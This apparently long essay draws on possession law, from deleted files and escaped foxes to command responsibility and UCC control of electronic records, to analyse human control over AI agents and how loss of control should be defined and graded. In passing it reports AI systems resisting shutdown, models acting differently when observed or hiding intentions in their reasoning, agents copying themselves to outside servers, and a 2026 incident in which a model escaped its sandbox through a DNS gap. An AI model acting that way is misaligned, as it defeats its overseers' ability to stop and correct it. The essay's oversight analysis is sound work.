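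Robertson Williams had permission to use a Houston apartment that another man lived in and a third man leased. Police saw him on the balcony with a pistol, and inside they found the pistol and two other guns. He did not dispute possessing two of the three, but the trial court also held him responsible for the third, a stolen revolver under the bedroom dresser. The prosecution said the revolver was plainly visible and produced a photograph of it. The appeal judges pointed out that the photographer had known where it was, taken the picture from a low angle and used a bright flash. They found too little evidence that Williams knew about the revolver, even under the lower standard of proof that applies to sentencing. Without the third gun, his recommended sentence fell from 92–115 months to 63–78 months. The ruling is not a precedent.

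A person can also possess something jointly while away from it. *Possession Offences*, a guide for Canadian lawyers, describes the case of a Ms Pham, who was out when police searched her apartment and found drugs. The courts held that she possessed them jointly with her roommate, and the Supreme Court of Canada (2006) dismissed her appeal.

An arrest requires much less evidence than a conviction. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that police could arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine, after none of them would say whose it was. A list of everyone who had access to an AI system would similarly help investigators know whom to question after an accident. It would not show which of these people was supposed to be watching the system.

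Access is weaker evidence about any one person when more people have it. If only the operator could log in to stop the freight company's agent, her login would be fairly good evidence that the company relied on her to do it. If forty employees could log in, the inspector would need other evidence connecting one of them with the task, such as a name on that night's rota. The extra accounts would make it harder to find the person in charge, even if the company had added them to make the system safer.

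### Developers, companies, operators and governments

Read literally, Canada's paragraph on joint possession would cover almost everyone involved with the freight company's agent. The model runs on the developer's servers with the company's knowledge and consent. The operator also knows about it, and so does a government agency that has approved the company's use of it. *Terrence* would exclude anyone who can only watch. An agency that receives monthly reports but cannot intervene is like a passenger, even if it approves of the arrangement.

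The others do not all have the same power. The developer can cut off the model but cannot call back a lorry. The operator can stop new orders immediately, but perhaps only the company can change the instructions that led to the bad orders. A government agency that can order the developer to withdraw the model has power through somebody else, as Al-Rekabi had through his brother. Calling all of this "shared control" hides the fact that only one of them may have the power to correct a particular fault.

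Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control of weapons in a similar way. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. Operators guide it, observe it and end an attack that goes wrong. The article argues that operators may have the least control of the three groups, even though people tend to think of them as the ultimate safeguard, because they get tired, defer to the machine or cannot keep up with it.

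This correction is useful and fits the freight company well. But in joint possession, people possess a thing at the same time, whereas the control in this account is spread over years. An engineer who chose the training data two years ago can't do anything about tonight's fault, and may since have left the company. If everyone in the chain has a share of control, each person can also easily treat the others as the safeguard. The article's recommendation that states specify where, when and by whom human judgment is exercised would help here.

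### Three ways to share a stop button

Suppose the freight company wants more protection than one operator can give, so it has the operator share the power to stop the agent with its night manager and an engineer at the developer. Whether this makes a stop more likely depends on how the three share that power.

When three people share control of an AI system, one arrangement lets any of them stop it alone. Another requires all three to agree before it stops. In the third, any of them can stop it, but each assumes that one of the others will. This last arrangement usually comes about by accident, and on paper it is identical to the first because the same people have the same means of stopping it.

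Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that on a night when the agent goes wrong, each person working alone has a 50% chance of noticing and trying to stop it in time. On a night when nothing is wrong, each has a 5% chance of trying to stop it by mistake. Suppose that relying on the others cuts both chances by 70%, to 15% and 1.5%. Assume too that the three people notice or miss things independently.

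| Who can stop the agent | Chance of stopping it on a bad night | Chance of stopping it needlessly on a good night |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of three people | 87.5% | 14% |
| Three people, who must all agree | 12.5% | About 0.01% |
| Any one of three people, each relying on the others | 39% | 4% |

With the first arrangement, the agent keeps running on a bad night only if all three people miss the fault, a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If all three must agree to stop the agent, 12.5% is the chance that it stops. In the last row, adding two people makes the company less safe than it was with one operator. Three people would still be safer than one if each person's chance of acting stayed above about 21%, so some reliance on colleagues is tolerable.

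The 87.5% is probably too high, because the three people are likely looking at the same information. If the fault does not appear on their shared screen on 30% of bad nights, people watching only that screen can catch it on at most 70% of those nights, however many of them there are. If each person's overall chance of stopping the agent is still 50%, the chance that at least one of the three stops it is about 68%. A second source of information, such as phone calls from drivers, might then help more than a fourth supervisor.

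Letting anyone stop the agent would also cause more needless stops, on about one night in seven instead of one in twenty. If each one strands thirty lorries, the manager will soon want to require a second opinion before a stop. That would be sensible for a decision that can wait until morning, but dangerous when a lorry leaves every two minutes.

Requiring agreement makes more sense for starting something dangerous than for stopping it. The deposit boxes in the Illinois case needed a key from the renter and another from the company, so either could keep a box shut. Dual-key arrangements for nuclear weapons work the same way. If the freight agent needs approval from both the operator and the manager to spend more than £5,000, either can block the payment. A rule that just requires "two-person control" could mean that two people must agree to let the agent act or that two must agree to stop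 it, and these have opposite effects on safety.

It should also be clear whose command prevails. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Texas crash in which a car hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, overriding Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. We usually want a person to be able to override a machine, but here the override removed any protection the machine might have given. The freight company could have a similar problem if the operator stops the agent and the manager, seeing only that deliveries have stopped, restarts it a minute later.

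The company can avoid most of the third arrangement by making one person responsible at a time. An alarm would go to the operator first. If she did not answer within five minutes, it would go to the manager, and five minutes later to the engineer. The manager would have no reason to assume that the operator was dealing with it, since he would hear the alarm only when she had not answered. The drawback is delay, since about five more lorries would have left by the time the alarm reached the engineer.

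### A jury divides the blame for a crash

A driver and a car's manufacturer can each leave part of the driving to the other. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot switched on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

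Tesla maintained that the driver alone was to blame. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relays a report by the American site Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in the appeal on 9 July 2026. They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that the trial court had failed to apply a cap in Florida law, and that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

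The percentages measure blame, not shares of control. Shares of blame have to add up to 100%, but two people can each have a brake that stops the car completely. At the moment that mattered, McGee had a brake but was not looking at the road, and no Tesla employee could have braked for him. Tesla's influence came from its earlier decisions about how Autopilot would work and what it would do if the driver stopped paying attention. McGee was relying on a car whose design depended on him, which is close to the third way of sharing a stop button.

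The verdict gives manufacturers a reason to plan for drivers who look away, instead of treating the driver as a complete safeguard. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a developer could not escape responsibility merely by showing that its customer employed an operator. But the jury put most of the fault on McGee, so the verdict does not excuse drivers who leave everything to the machine.

The three states' concern about innovation is serious. Large damages could lead a company to withdraw a driver-assistance feature that prevents more crashes than it causes. They could also lead it to monitor drivers better, and it is hard to know in advance which it would do. A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

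### When a developer's influence is the danger

The Pentagon has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has too much influence over the Claude models it develops. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

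The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

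These decisions may be consistent. A supplier's influence could be a real security risk, and officials could still have acted to punish the supplier for speaking out. The California decision protects a developer that argues publicly for limits on the use of its models, but it does not imply that the developer should be able to enforce those limits itself. The appeals court's reasoning is more about who should hold control, and as a general principle it suggests that the military should not have to share control with a company.

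There is a good case for that principle. A commander who relies on a system needs to know that nobody outside the chain of command can alter it or switch it off during an operation. Voters can also remove a government but have no say in who runs an AI company. However, someone who can refuse is a check on misuse, and that check matters most when the user is powerful. The developer may also be the first to find a fault in its model and the only one able to fix it.

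California's vetoed bill treated a developer's ability to shut down its model as a safeguard, so one law could require this ability while another excluded suppliers that had it. A company that sold one hosted model to both hospitals and the military might have to keep a shutdown switch for the hospitals but give it up for the military.

O'Brien distinguishes the right to control a thing from the ability to control it. If the military ran its own copy of an AI system on computers the developer could not reach, the developer could keep a contractual right to object to mass surveillance but lose the power to intervene. A developer could also have a remote switch but no say over which uses were acceptable. A government might have good reason to reject a remote switch held by a private company, but much weaker reason to reject a written ban on one kind of use.

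## When control is lost, given up or recoverable

A person can lose control of something that is still in their home. In November 2002, police raided the home of Porter, who worked in information technology, and seized two computers. The hard drives held thousands of unlawful images, most of which Porter had deleted before the raid. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether he still possessed the deleted files that remained on his disks.

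### Deleted files

*Deleted data may not amount to possession*, a forum post by trewmte, reproduces the judgment, which Lord Justice Dyson delivered. The trial judge had reasoned that a deleted file is still a file, so Porter possessed everything on his disks. Dyson thought this could lead to absurd results. About 2,700 of the images survived only as traces in the database of a picture-viewing program, and recovering them required equipment that the US government did not make available to the public. Dyson held that people stop controlling an image, and so stop possessing it, once they can no longer retrieve it, just as if they had destroyed a paper copy.

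Porter had also emptied 875 images and seven films from his recycle bin. He could have recovered them with software that anyone could download or buy, but there was no evidence that he had tried to get it. The prosecution argued that he possessed whatever he could recover, and the defence that he possessed only what he could open without first obtaining specialist software. Dyson left the question to juries, who should consider each defendant's knowledge and circumstances. A skilled user who already owns recovery software may still control the files in an emptied bin, while someone with neither may not. The court quashed Porter's convictions for possession because the trial judge had not put this question to the jury.

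The Court of Appeal applied the same test in *R v Rowe* (2008), after police found deleted files on floppy disks in Christopher Rowe's bedroom. According to Law Gazette's *R v Christopher Rowe*, the experts agreed that he would have needed specialist software to open them, which he did not appear to have. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had sent the case back to the court. CCRC's *Mr CH* explains that the trial judge had wrongly told the jurors to consider whether Rowe possessed the disks, rather than the images. The appeal judges quashed all twelve convictions, even those for a few files he had not deleted, because a jury that saw only those files might have doubted that he knew about them.

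Thomas (2011), in *USA v. Andrew Flyer*, reached a similar result for the Ninth Circuit. The images in one count were in unallocated space, the part of a hard drive where deleted data stays until something overwrites it. The prosecutors conceded they could not show that Flyer knew the files were there or had the forensic software to see them, but argued that deleting a file is a way of exercising control over it. Thomas held that deletion alone did not prove possession on or about the date in the count, and reversed the conviction on that count.

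The prosecutors were right that deleting a file requires control of it, but deletion is usually the last control the person exercises over the file. Similarly, deciding to publish a model's weights is usually the last control a developer exercises over strangers' copies. A finding that somebody controls an AI system should therefore specify the date, and sometimes the time of day, to which it applies.

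Under Dyson's test, two people with identical disks may possess different files because their technical skills differ. A comment in Police Professional's *Indecent images deleted from computers* called this "obviously unsatisfactory", since a computer expert could give up possession of a file only by throwing the laptop into a river or something similar. That is a fair complaint about a criminal law, which should treat people alike. But it makes sense for a safety rule to depend on skill, because a skilled operator can stop things that an unskilled one cannot.

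If the only engineer at the freight company who knows how to stop its agent leaves in March, the servers, passwords and stop script remain, but nobody on the night shift can use them. On Dyson's reasoning, the company may well have lost control in March, even though nobody touched the agent. It could hire a contractor to work out the script, just as Porter could have bought recovery software, but the night shift could not stop the agent in the meantime.

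Dyson expected control to spread as software improved and more people learned to use computers. A jury might soon decide that a defendant had control of a file when an earlier jury would have decided otherwise. With AI, people can also lose control, because a procedure that stops this year's agent may fail on next year's. An inspector's finding that the company controls its agent should therefore expire when the company changes the model or loses the staff who know how to stop the agent.

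He also suggested, without deciding the point, that prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant did not believe the images were beyond his control. This would protect a defendant who honestly thought he had got rid of them. A safety rule should ignore such beliefs, because an operator who trusts a broken stop button still cannot stop the agent.

### Escaped animals

Animals are a better model than deleted files for an agent that keeps acting after people lose control of it, because a deleted file stays where it is. Lawyers have also debated the possession of animals for much longer. Piro's *Consuetudo revertendi e allevamenti* describes how Roman jurists struggled to classify possession of living beings, which could walk away from whoever held them.

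Under *Justinian's Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law, a captured wild animal belongs to its captor while he keeps it in custody, and stops being his when it recovers its natural liberty. This happens when it is out of his sight, or when he can still see it but would find it difficult to pursue. The same rule covers a swarm of bees that leaves its hive. The test is quite practical, since an owner can usually tell whether he can see his bees and whether he has any chance of catching them.

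Animals that habitually go away and come back, such as pigeons, peacocks and certain tamed deer, remain the owner's as long as they intend to return. Justinian treated them as losing that intention when they abandon the habit of returning. Chickens and geese are not wild, so they remain the owner's no matter how far they fly.

The New York judges in *Pierson v. Post* (1805) relied on this Roman law. The Ames Foundation's *Establishing the Distinction Between Meus and Tuus* reprints the judgment. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on a beach when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Judge Tompkins held that Post had never possessed the fox, because pursuit alone was not enough. A hunter has to bring the animal within his "certain control" by seizing it, wounding it mortally and keeping up the chase, or trapping it so that it cannot escape.

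Judge Livingston dissented. He thought a panel of sportsmen should have decided the question, and that a hunter with a reasonable prospect of catching the fox should have a right to it. That may be fairer to the person who did the work. But Tompkins wanted certainty and fewer quarrels, and people can agree more easily on whether a fox is in a net than on whether somebody was about to catch it. Certainty matters for an AI standard too. Engineers who expect to regain control of a faulty agent within a few hours have a reasonable prospect of control, but the agent is not under their control in the meantime.

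Tompkins also quoted the Dutch jurist Grotius, who accepted that a person could take possession of an animal with a trap if the trap was in the person's power and the animal could not get out. AI developers use something like a trap when they train a model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. Grotius's conditions are a good start for inspecting a sandbox. A developer who owns every machine in it still fails the second condition if the model can reach the internet.

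Pursuit carries more legal weight when someone already has the animal. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that a deer that leaves a park remains in the owner's possession if the keeper pursues it instantly. The Supreme Court of Colorado quoted this passage in *E. A. Stephens & Co. v. Albers* (Burke, 1927) when deciding who owned the pelt of a silver fox.

The fox's owner had paid $750 for him. Within two weeks the fox slipped through a gate left unfastened at feeding time, and her cry for help frightened him into jumping the outer fence. She had to give up the chase at nightfall. The next evening a rancher about six miles away shot him near a chicken house, and a trapper sold the pelt to a dealer for $75. Burke thought the old rule about wild animals did not suit a modern fur industry and upheld the owner's claim. The fox had identifying tattoos in his ears, silver foxes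 did not live wild in that area, and the dealer was an expert who should have been suspicious.

The owner therefore kept her title, but she had no control over McKenzie Duncan once he was over the fence. Similarly, a developer could identify its model on a stranger's server by a hidden mark in the weights. The mark might help the developer win a lawsuit, but would not help it switch the model off.

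Burke also separated ownership from liability. If someone carries a rattlesnake into a neighbour's house and it bites a child, he is liable whether or not he owns the snake, because he put a dangerous animal where it could hurt people. Like the cruise-control cases, this supports holding a company answerable for an agent it no longer controls.

The New York Appellate Term had been less favorable to an owner in *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898). An animal dealer caught a sea lion off the coast of California and sent it east by rail. It escaped there, and a fisherman caught it in the Atlantic. The dealer argued that the sea lion could not have regained its natural liberty in an ocean where its kind did not live. The court held that his right had lasted only as long as his "actual control", and that an animal is at liberty once it has escaped "from all artificial restraint" of its own volition and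 can follow its inclinations.

By the same reasoning, an AI agent that had copied itself to a rented server would be out of human control even if it would run out of money and stop within a week. The sea lion's prospects in the Atlantic did not matter to the judges. The agent's poor prospects would reduce the danger, but nobody would be restraining it during that week.

### Commanders and soldiers

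Soldiers resemble AI agents in a way that foxes do not, since they understand instructions and can disobey them. International criminal law makes commanders responsible for certain crimes by their subordinates if they had effective control over them and failed to act. The leading case takes its name from Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic* (1998) summarises the trial judgment. (The ICTY was the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.)

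In February 2001 the tribunal's appeal judges held that effective control requires "material abilities" to prevent subordinates' offences or to punish the offenders. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, a page by the body that took over the tribunal's work, records their view that substantial influence is not enough. According to IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, formal authority, such as rank, gives a court some reason to assume effective control, but the prosecution still has to prove it. IRMCT's *Failure to prevent or punish* quotes a later judgment in which the judges drew on the Čelebići trial and looked "beyond formal competence to actual capacity".

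This is close to what an AI inspector needs. A developer that spent months shaping a model's behaviour has substantial influence over every copy, including those on strangers' servers, but may have no material ability to prevent what those copies do. A job title is a reason to first ask a particular person to stop the agent, but it should be disregarded if she cannot.

However, the judges never set a fixed threshold for control. IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* reports that there is no definitive list of indicators and that the relevant ones depend on the case. A court can work this way because it hears months of evidence about one camp or one brigade. A company preparing for an inspection would want to know what the inspector will measure. The burden of proof should also change. A commander gets the benefit of the doubt at a criminal trial, but a company that wants to run a dangerous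 system should have to show that it can stop the system.

The words "or punish" cause a further difficulty. A judgment reproduced by Case Matrix Network held that a commander who cannot prevent a crime may still have effective control if he can punish the offender. Punishment makes sense for soldiers, because those who see a comrade go to prison may behave better. The freight company can retrain or delete an agent that sent out the wrong lorries, but that would not bring the lorries back, and nobody knows whether the prospect of deletion would deter an agent. An AI standard that borrowed from Čelebići should keep the ability to prevent and leave out the ability to punish.

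### Good behaviour under observation

Control of an animal, a soldier or an AI agent depends on a fence, a habit or an order. Any of these can fail while the paperwork still names the same person as in charge.

The comparison is weakest on habit. Justinian inferred a pigeon's intention to return from whether it usually came home. An inspector might likewise infer from a thousand successful shutdown drills that an AI agent will stop in a real emergency. But an AI system may behave well because somebody is observing it, whereas a pigeon has no reason to fly home only when its keeper is watching. Gruetzemacher cites research in which AI systems resisted being shut down. If an agent can tell a drill from a real emergency, successful drills are mainly evidence of how it behaves in drills.

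Developers try to get round this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. That may help, but an inspector cannot easily confirm it, so she should give more weight to a way of stopping the agent that does not need its cooperation, such as cutting off the computers it runs on.

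Copying is another problem, because a model, unlike a fox, can be in many places at once. Burke discussed a similar problem with a new Colorado law, which he was glad he did not have to apply. The law let owners keep their title to escaped fur-bearing animals indefinitely. It apparently covered muskrats, which could multiply by 1,500% a year, and nobody was responsible for sorting the escaped animals' offspring from the wild ones. Somebody who copies a model can also train the copies further, so investigators who recover one might not know how many descendants remain.

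### Losing control and giving it up

Property lawyers distinguish abandonment, which is voluntary, from loss, which is not. Deleting a file on purpose and having a fox jump the fence both end the holder's control, but only the deletion is voluntary. Under the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Eads v. Brazelton* (1861), whoever first takes an abandoned thing may keep it, while the finder of a lost thing has a right to it against everyone except the owner.

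People rarely announce that they are abandoning something, so judges infer the intention from their conduct. *Eads* concerned a steamboat that had lain in the Mississippi for nearly thirty years. The river had shifted, and an island had formed over the wreck. The owners had made no effort to save it, and according to a summary from the Arkansas courts, the law would imply an abandonment in those circumstances.

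Giving up the chase is weaker evidence. Burke said that McKenzie Duncan's owner had abandoned her pursuit "by compulsion", because it was dark. The lawyer opposing the sea lion's owner argued that the owner had abandoned the animal by immediately giving up hope of recovering it, but the judges did not need to decide this.

Losing control of an AI calls for a different response from giving it up. If the freight company loses control of its agent, it should raise the alarm and try to regain control. If it gives up control deliberately, the more important question is whether it was entitled to do so. The steamboat's owners gave up only their own property, whereas a company that lets an agent run unsupervised also makes a decision for everyone on the road.

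In November 2026 AI leaders disagreed publicly about giving up control on a much larger scale. On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

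Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction concerns what the AI does. The law of abandonment suggests also considering whether people can take the decision back. Someone who hands a life-critical task to a machine for an afternoon and resumes it in the evening has delegated it. Someone could also give up a dull task for good. The view Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees could refer to a temporary or a permanent handover, which are very different proposals. Wang and Altman want humans in charge, but that leaves open which decisions people may delegate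 and how they would get them back.

People can also give up control without deciding to. Suppose a town lets an AI system plan its bus timetables. At first the council can go back to last year's timetable whenever it likes. Then it dismisses its planners to save money and stops keeping its own records. After five years nobody at the council can run the buses without the system, though no councillor ever voted for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this passive loss of control separately. It seems similar to the case of the steamboat, whose owners also did nothing for years.

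But it would be a mistake to infer from the council's neglect that it intended to give up the job. Inferring abandonment from neglect caused little trouble for a wreck that nobody had tried to save. With the buses, the same inference would mean the council could claim to have given up the job willingly, so that there was no loss to report. A rule for AI should count control as given up only if a person with the authority to give it up decided to do so and recorded the decision, and should count every other case as loss.

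### OpenAI's pause

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is a good test of these ideas because people lost control of a system for a few hours and then regained it. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It used the gap to reach a public chatbot service. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

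Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept going for about two and a half hours after the alert. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, states that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

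The definitions of loss of control give different answers about those hours.

| Definition | Was it a loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | OpenAI regained control within hours, and doing so was not extremely costly |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | The automatic stop failed, so people could not reliably shut the model down |
| California and New York | No | The reports mention no death or injury, and no risk of harm on the scale of a catastrophe |
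| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The model departed from rules that its designers had set |
| RAND | Unclear | Oversight failed to constrain the model, but the consequences may not have been potentially catastrophic |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Unclear | It depends on whether the people on duty could have stopped the run sooner |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | The model left its safety constraints when it reached the internet |
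| Chin and colleagues | Probably, for a time | People could detect the problem, but the intervention did not work in time |

This looks like a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. The weapons definitions of meaningful human control mostly concern attacks, so they do not apply directly. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition does not seem to have been met, because the model's behaviour did not respond to its designers' reasons for keeping it off the internet.

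An eleven-day pause is very expensive for a company like OpenAI, but the expense is not a good reason to reject the Safety Report's "No". OpenAI chose to keep its systems idle after it had regained control, presumably to avoid a repeat. If the cost of precautions counted towards a loss of control, a careful company would look worse than a careless one that restarted the same evening.

The sandbox was in OpenAI's power, but it failed Grotius's second condition because the model could get out. OpenAI owned the computers throughout, but on Dyson's reasoning that doesn't prove it controlled what was happening on them. However, the monitors had the model in sight within 15 minutes. If OpenAI's staff had started to shut it down at once, they would have resembled Blackstone's keeper, who keeps possession of the deer by running after it.

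The events between the alert and the end of the run therefore matter. Staff may have tried to stop the model and failed, waited for the automatic system, or not seen the alert. A better switch would help only in the first case.

OpenAI has since built a better way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across its research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. That last feature is a sensible response to the September incident, in which a safeguard failed and the model carried on.

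Thirty-five seconds is also a figure that an inspector could check with a stopwatch, and the definitions of loss of control contain nothing like it. But it is measured only from the moment somebody decides to stop the model. Under the procedures Fortune described in August, the monitoring tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run if they cannot. If those limits still apply, a model could run for an hour after the first detection before anyone has to decide whether to stop it. In that hour, an agent that sent out a lorry every two minutes would dispatch about thirty. The 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total time between detection and shutdown.

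In September the alert came sooner than those procedures required, but the pause was delayed. An alert that nobody could dismiss should have led to a pause within 45 minutes of the breach, but the model ran for about two hours longer. A standard should therefore measure the time from the first forbidden action to the last. It could also record when the alert came and when somebody decided to act, so the company knows which part to shorten.

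### Recovery as a measure of severity

The Safety Report and the courts consider different kinds of recovery. Dyson considered whether Porter, with the skill and software he had, could access a file on the day of the raid. The Safety Report's definition depends on whether anyone could eventually regain control, and how difficult that would be. Any definition of control has to include the ability to access the system now. The prospect of eventual recovery is better used to measure how bad the loss was.

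People need to recognise a loss of control while it is happening, which is one reason not to define it by how hard recovery would be. McKenzie Duncan's owner, standing at the fence in the dark, could not know whether anyone would find him, but she knew that she could neither see nor catch him. An operator can likewise report that an agent has ignored three stop commands. If she first had to establish that recovery would be extremely costly or impossible, she would have to wait to report a loss of control, and help may be most useful in the early hours.

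Recovery also depends on what other people have prepared. Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering can turn an impossible recovery into an extremely costly one, for example by giving people a physical way to shut down power infrastructure quickly. Even better preparation might make recovery cheap, and the same behaviour by the same system would then no longer count as a loss of control under the Safety Report. The preparations would make the incident less severe, which is a good reason to make them, but the operator would be just as unable to stop the agent.

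A recovery can also turn out to be false. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start up again when people relax their containment. Officials who thought they had ended an incident, and so decided it was not a loss of control, might have to change their minds a month later.

There is a serious argument for the narrower definition, which Gruetzemacher adopts because catastrophic incidents need a different and more urgent response. If "loss of control" covers both a model that reaches a chatbot for three hours and a system that nobody can ever switch off, governments may hear the phrase so often that they stop reacting to it. Stix and colleagues similarly worry about false alarms.

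Grading incidents would deal with most of this. Each report could state how long the system ran after people tried to stop it, what it cost to regain control, and whether any copy might still be running. A report of a short lapse inside a laboratory would go to an inspector, while a report of a system that nobody could stop would go to a head of government. Gruetzemacher's distinction between costly and impossible recovery would still help officials choose a response, and they could revise the grade as they learned more. The operator would only have to report that she had tried to stop the agent and that it was still running.

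## How statutes define control of digital assets

Traders need to know who possesses certain paper documents. When a carrier takes coffee aboard a ship, it issues a bill of lading, and at the destination it hands the coffee to whoever presents that bill. A merchant can therefore sell the cargo while it is at sea by passing the bill to a buyer. This works because only one person at a time can hold the paper.

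If a merchant emails three buyers a scan of a document that entitles its holder to a shipment of coffee, each buyer has a perfect copy and could claim the same coffee. The UK government's notes on a 2023 law about such documents, *Legal background*, call this "double spending". Lawyers who wanted paperless trade had to define what it means to hold a document that anyone can copy. Their definitions are more exact than anything the courts have produced for drugs and guns, and they are relevant to AI models because those are also files.

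### The elements of control

The most detailed definition is in section 12-105 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model code that American states enact as their own law. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*. A person controls an electronic record if all of the following are true:

- The person has the power to enjoy "substantially all the benefit" of the record.
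- The person has the exclusive power to prevent others from enjoying substantially all of that benefit.
- The person has the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else.
- The person can readily identify itself as having these powers.

To spend a bitcoin, for example, its holder needs a private key, which is a secret number. A bitcoin has practically no use except to be spent, so whoever has the key can enjoy substantially all the benefit. Other people can see the bitcoin on a public ledger, but the word "substantially" allows for that. If nobody else has the key, the holder can also keep others from spending the bitcoin.

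The power to transfer needed more careful drafting because a bitcoin payment uses up one entry on the ledger and creates another, so the buyer never receives the seller's record. The section therefore also covers a transfer that gives the buyer control of a different record. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial FlashPoints June 2025* (2025), a newsletter for Illinois lawyers, adds that the transfer must end the seller's power to use the record, because otherwise the buyer's power would not be exclusive.

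Holders can identify themselves by an account number, an office or a cryptographic key instead of a name, so someone can prove to a lender that they control a bitcoin while remaining anonymous. That suits commerce, but an inspector of AI systems would want to know which person to contact.

These powers must come from the record, from something attached to it or from the system that stores it. A kidnapper who can force the owner to hand over a bitcoin does not meet this requirement, because his power over it does not come from the ledger. The requirement is narrower than the law of possession, under which Al-Rekabi could control a pistol because his brother did as he asked.

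### Shared keys and custodians

Under section 12-105, a power can be exclusive even if two people share it, but the section lists arrangements that do not count as sharing. Suppose that Ana and Ben have keys to the same asset, and that the same arrangement governs both transferring it and keeping others out.

| Who can use the powers | Who has exclusive power |
|---|---|
| Ana alone or Ben alone | Both |
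| Only Ana and Ben together, after buying the asset from someone else | Both |
| Only Ana and Ben together, after Ben pledged the asset to Ana for a loan | Ben only |
| Ben alone, or Ana with Ben's agreement | Ben only |

In the third row, Ana is a lender who would need Ben's help to sell the asset if he stopped repaying her, so it would be misleading to say that she controlled her security. In the last row, Ana can do nothing without Ben, who can do everything alone. The freight company's operator would be in Ana's position if she needed her manager's agreement to stop the agent but he could stop it alone. Under the section, her power would not be exclusive, which seems right.

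The first two rows are less helpful for AI. The code treats them alike because both keep outsiders from taking the asset. But in an emergency, an agent that either of two people can stop is much safer than one that both must agree to stop.

The section also presumes that anyone who has the powers to exclude others and to transfer is the only one who has them. Without this presumption, a bitcoin's holder would have to prove that nobody else had a copy of the key, which is practically impossible. The presumption does little harm in trade, because a rival with the key will probably spend the bitcoin, and the holder will notice. But someone who has secretly copied an AI model might use it for years without the developer finding out. A safety rule should therefore require the developer to show how it keeps other people out.

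A person can also have control through someone else, such as a company that holds bitcoins for its customers. The company must have control itself and acknowledge that it has control on the customer's behalf. A buyer does not get control this way if the seller keeps the key and promises to hold the asset for the buyer. The company's acknowledgement creates no duty to the customer unless the company agrees to one or another law imposes it. This would be too weak for AI, because if a developer keeps its model on rented servers, an acknowledgement from the servers' owner would be of little use in an emergency without a duty to cut the power when the developer asks.

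### Other ways to draft the rule

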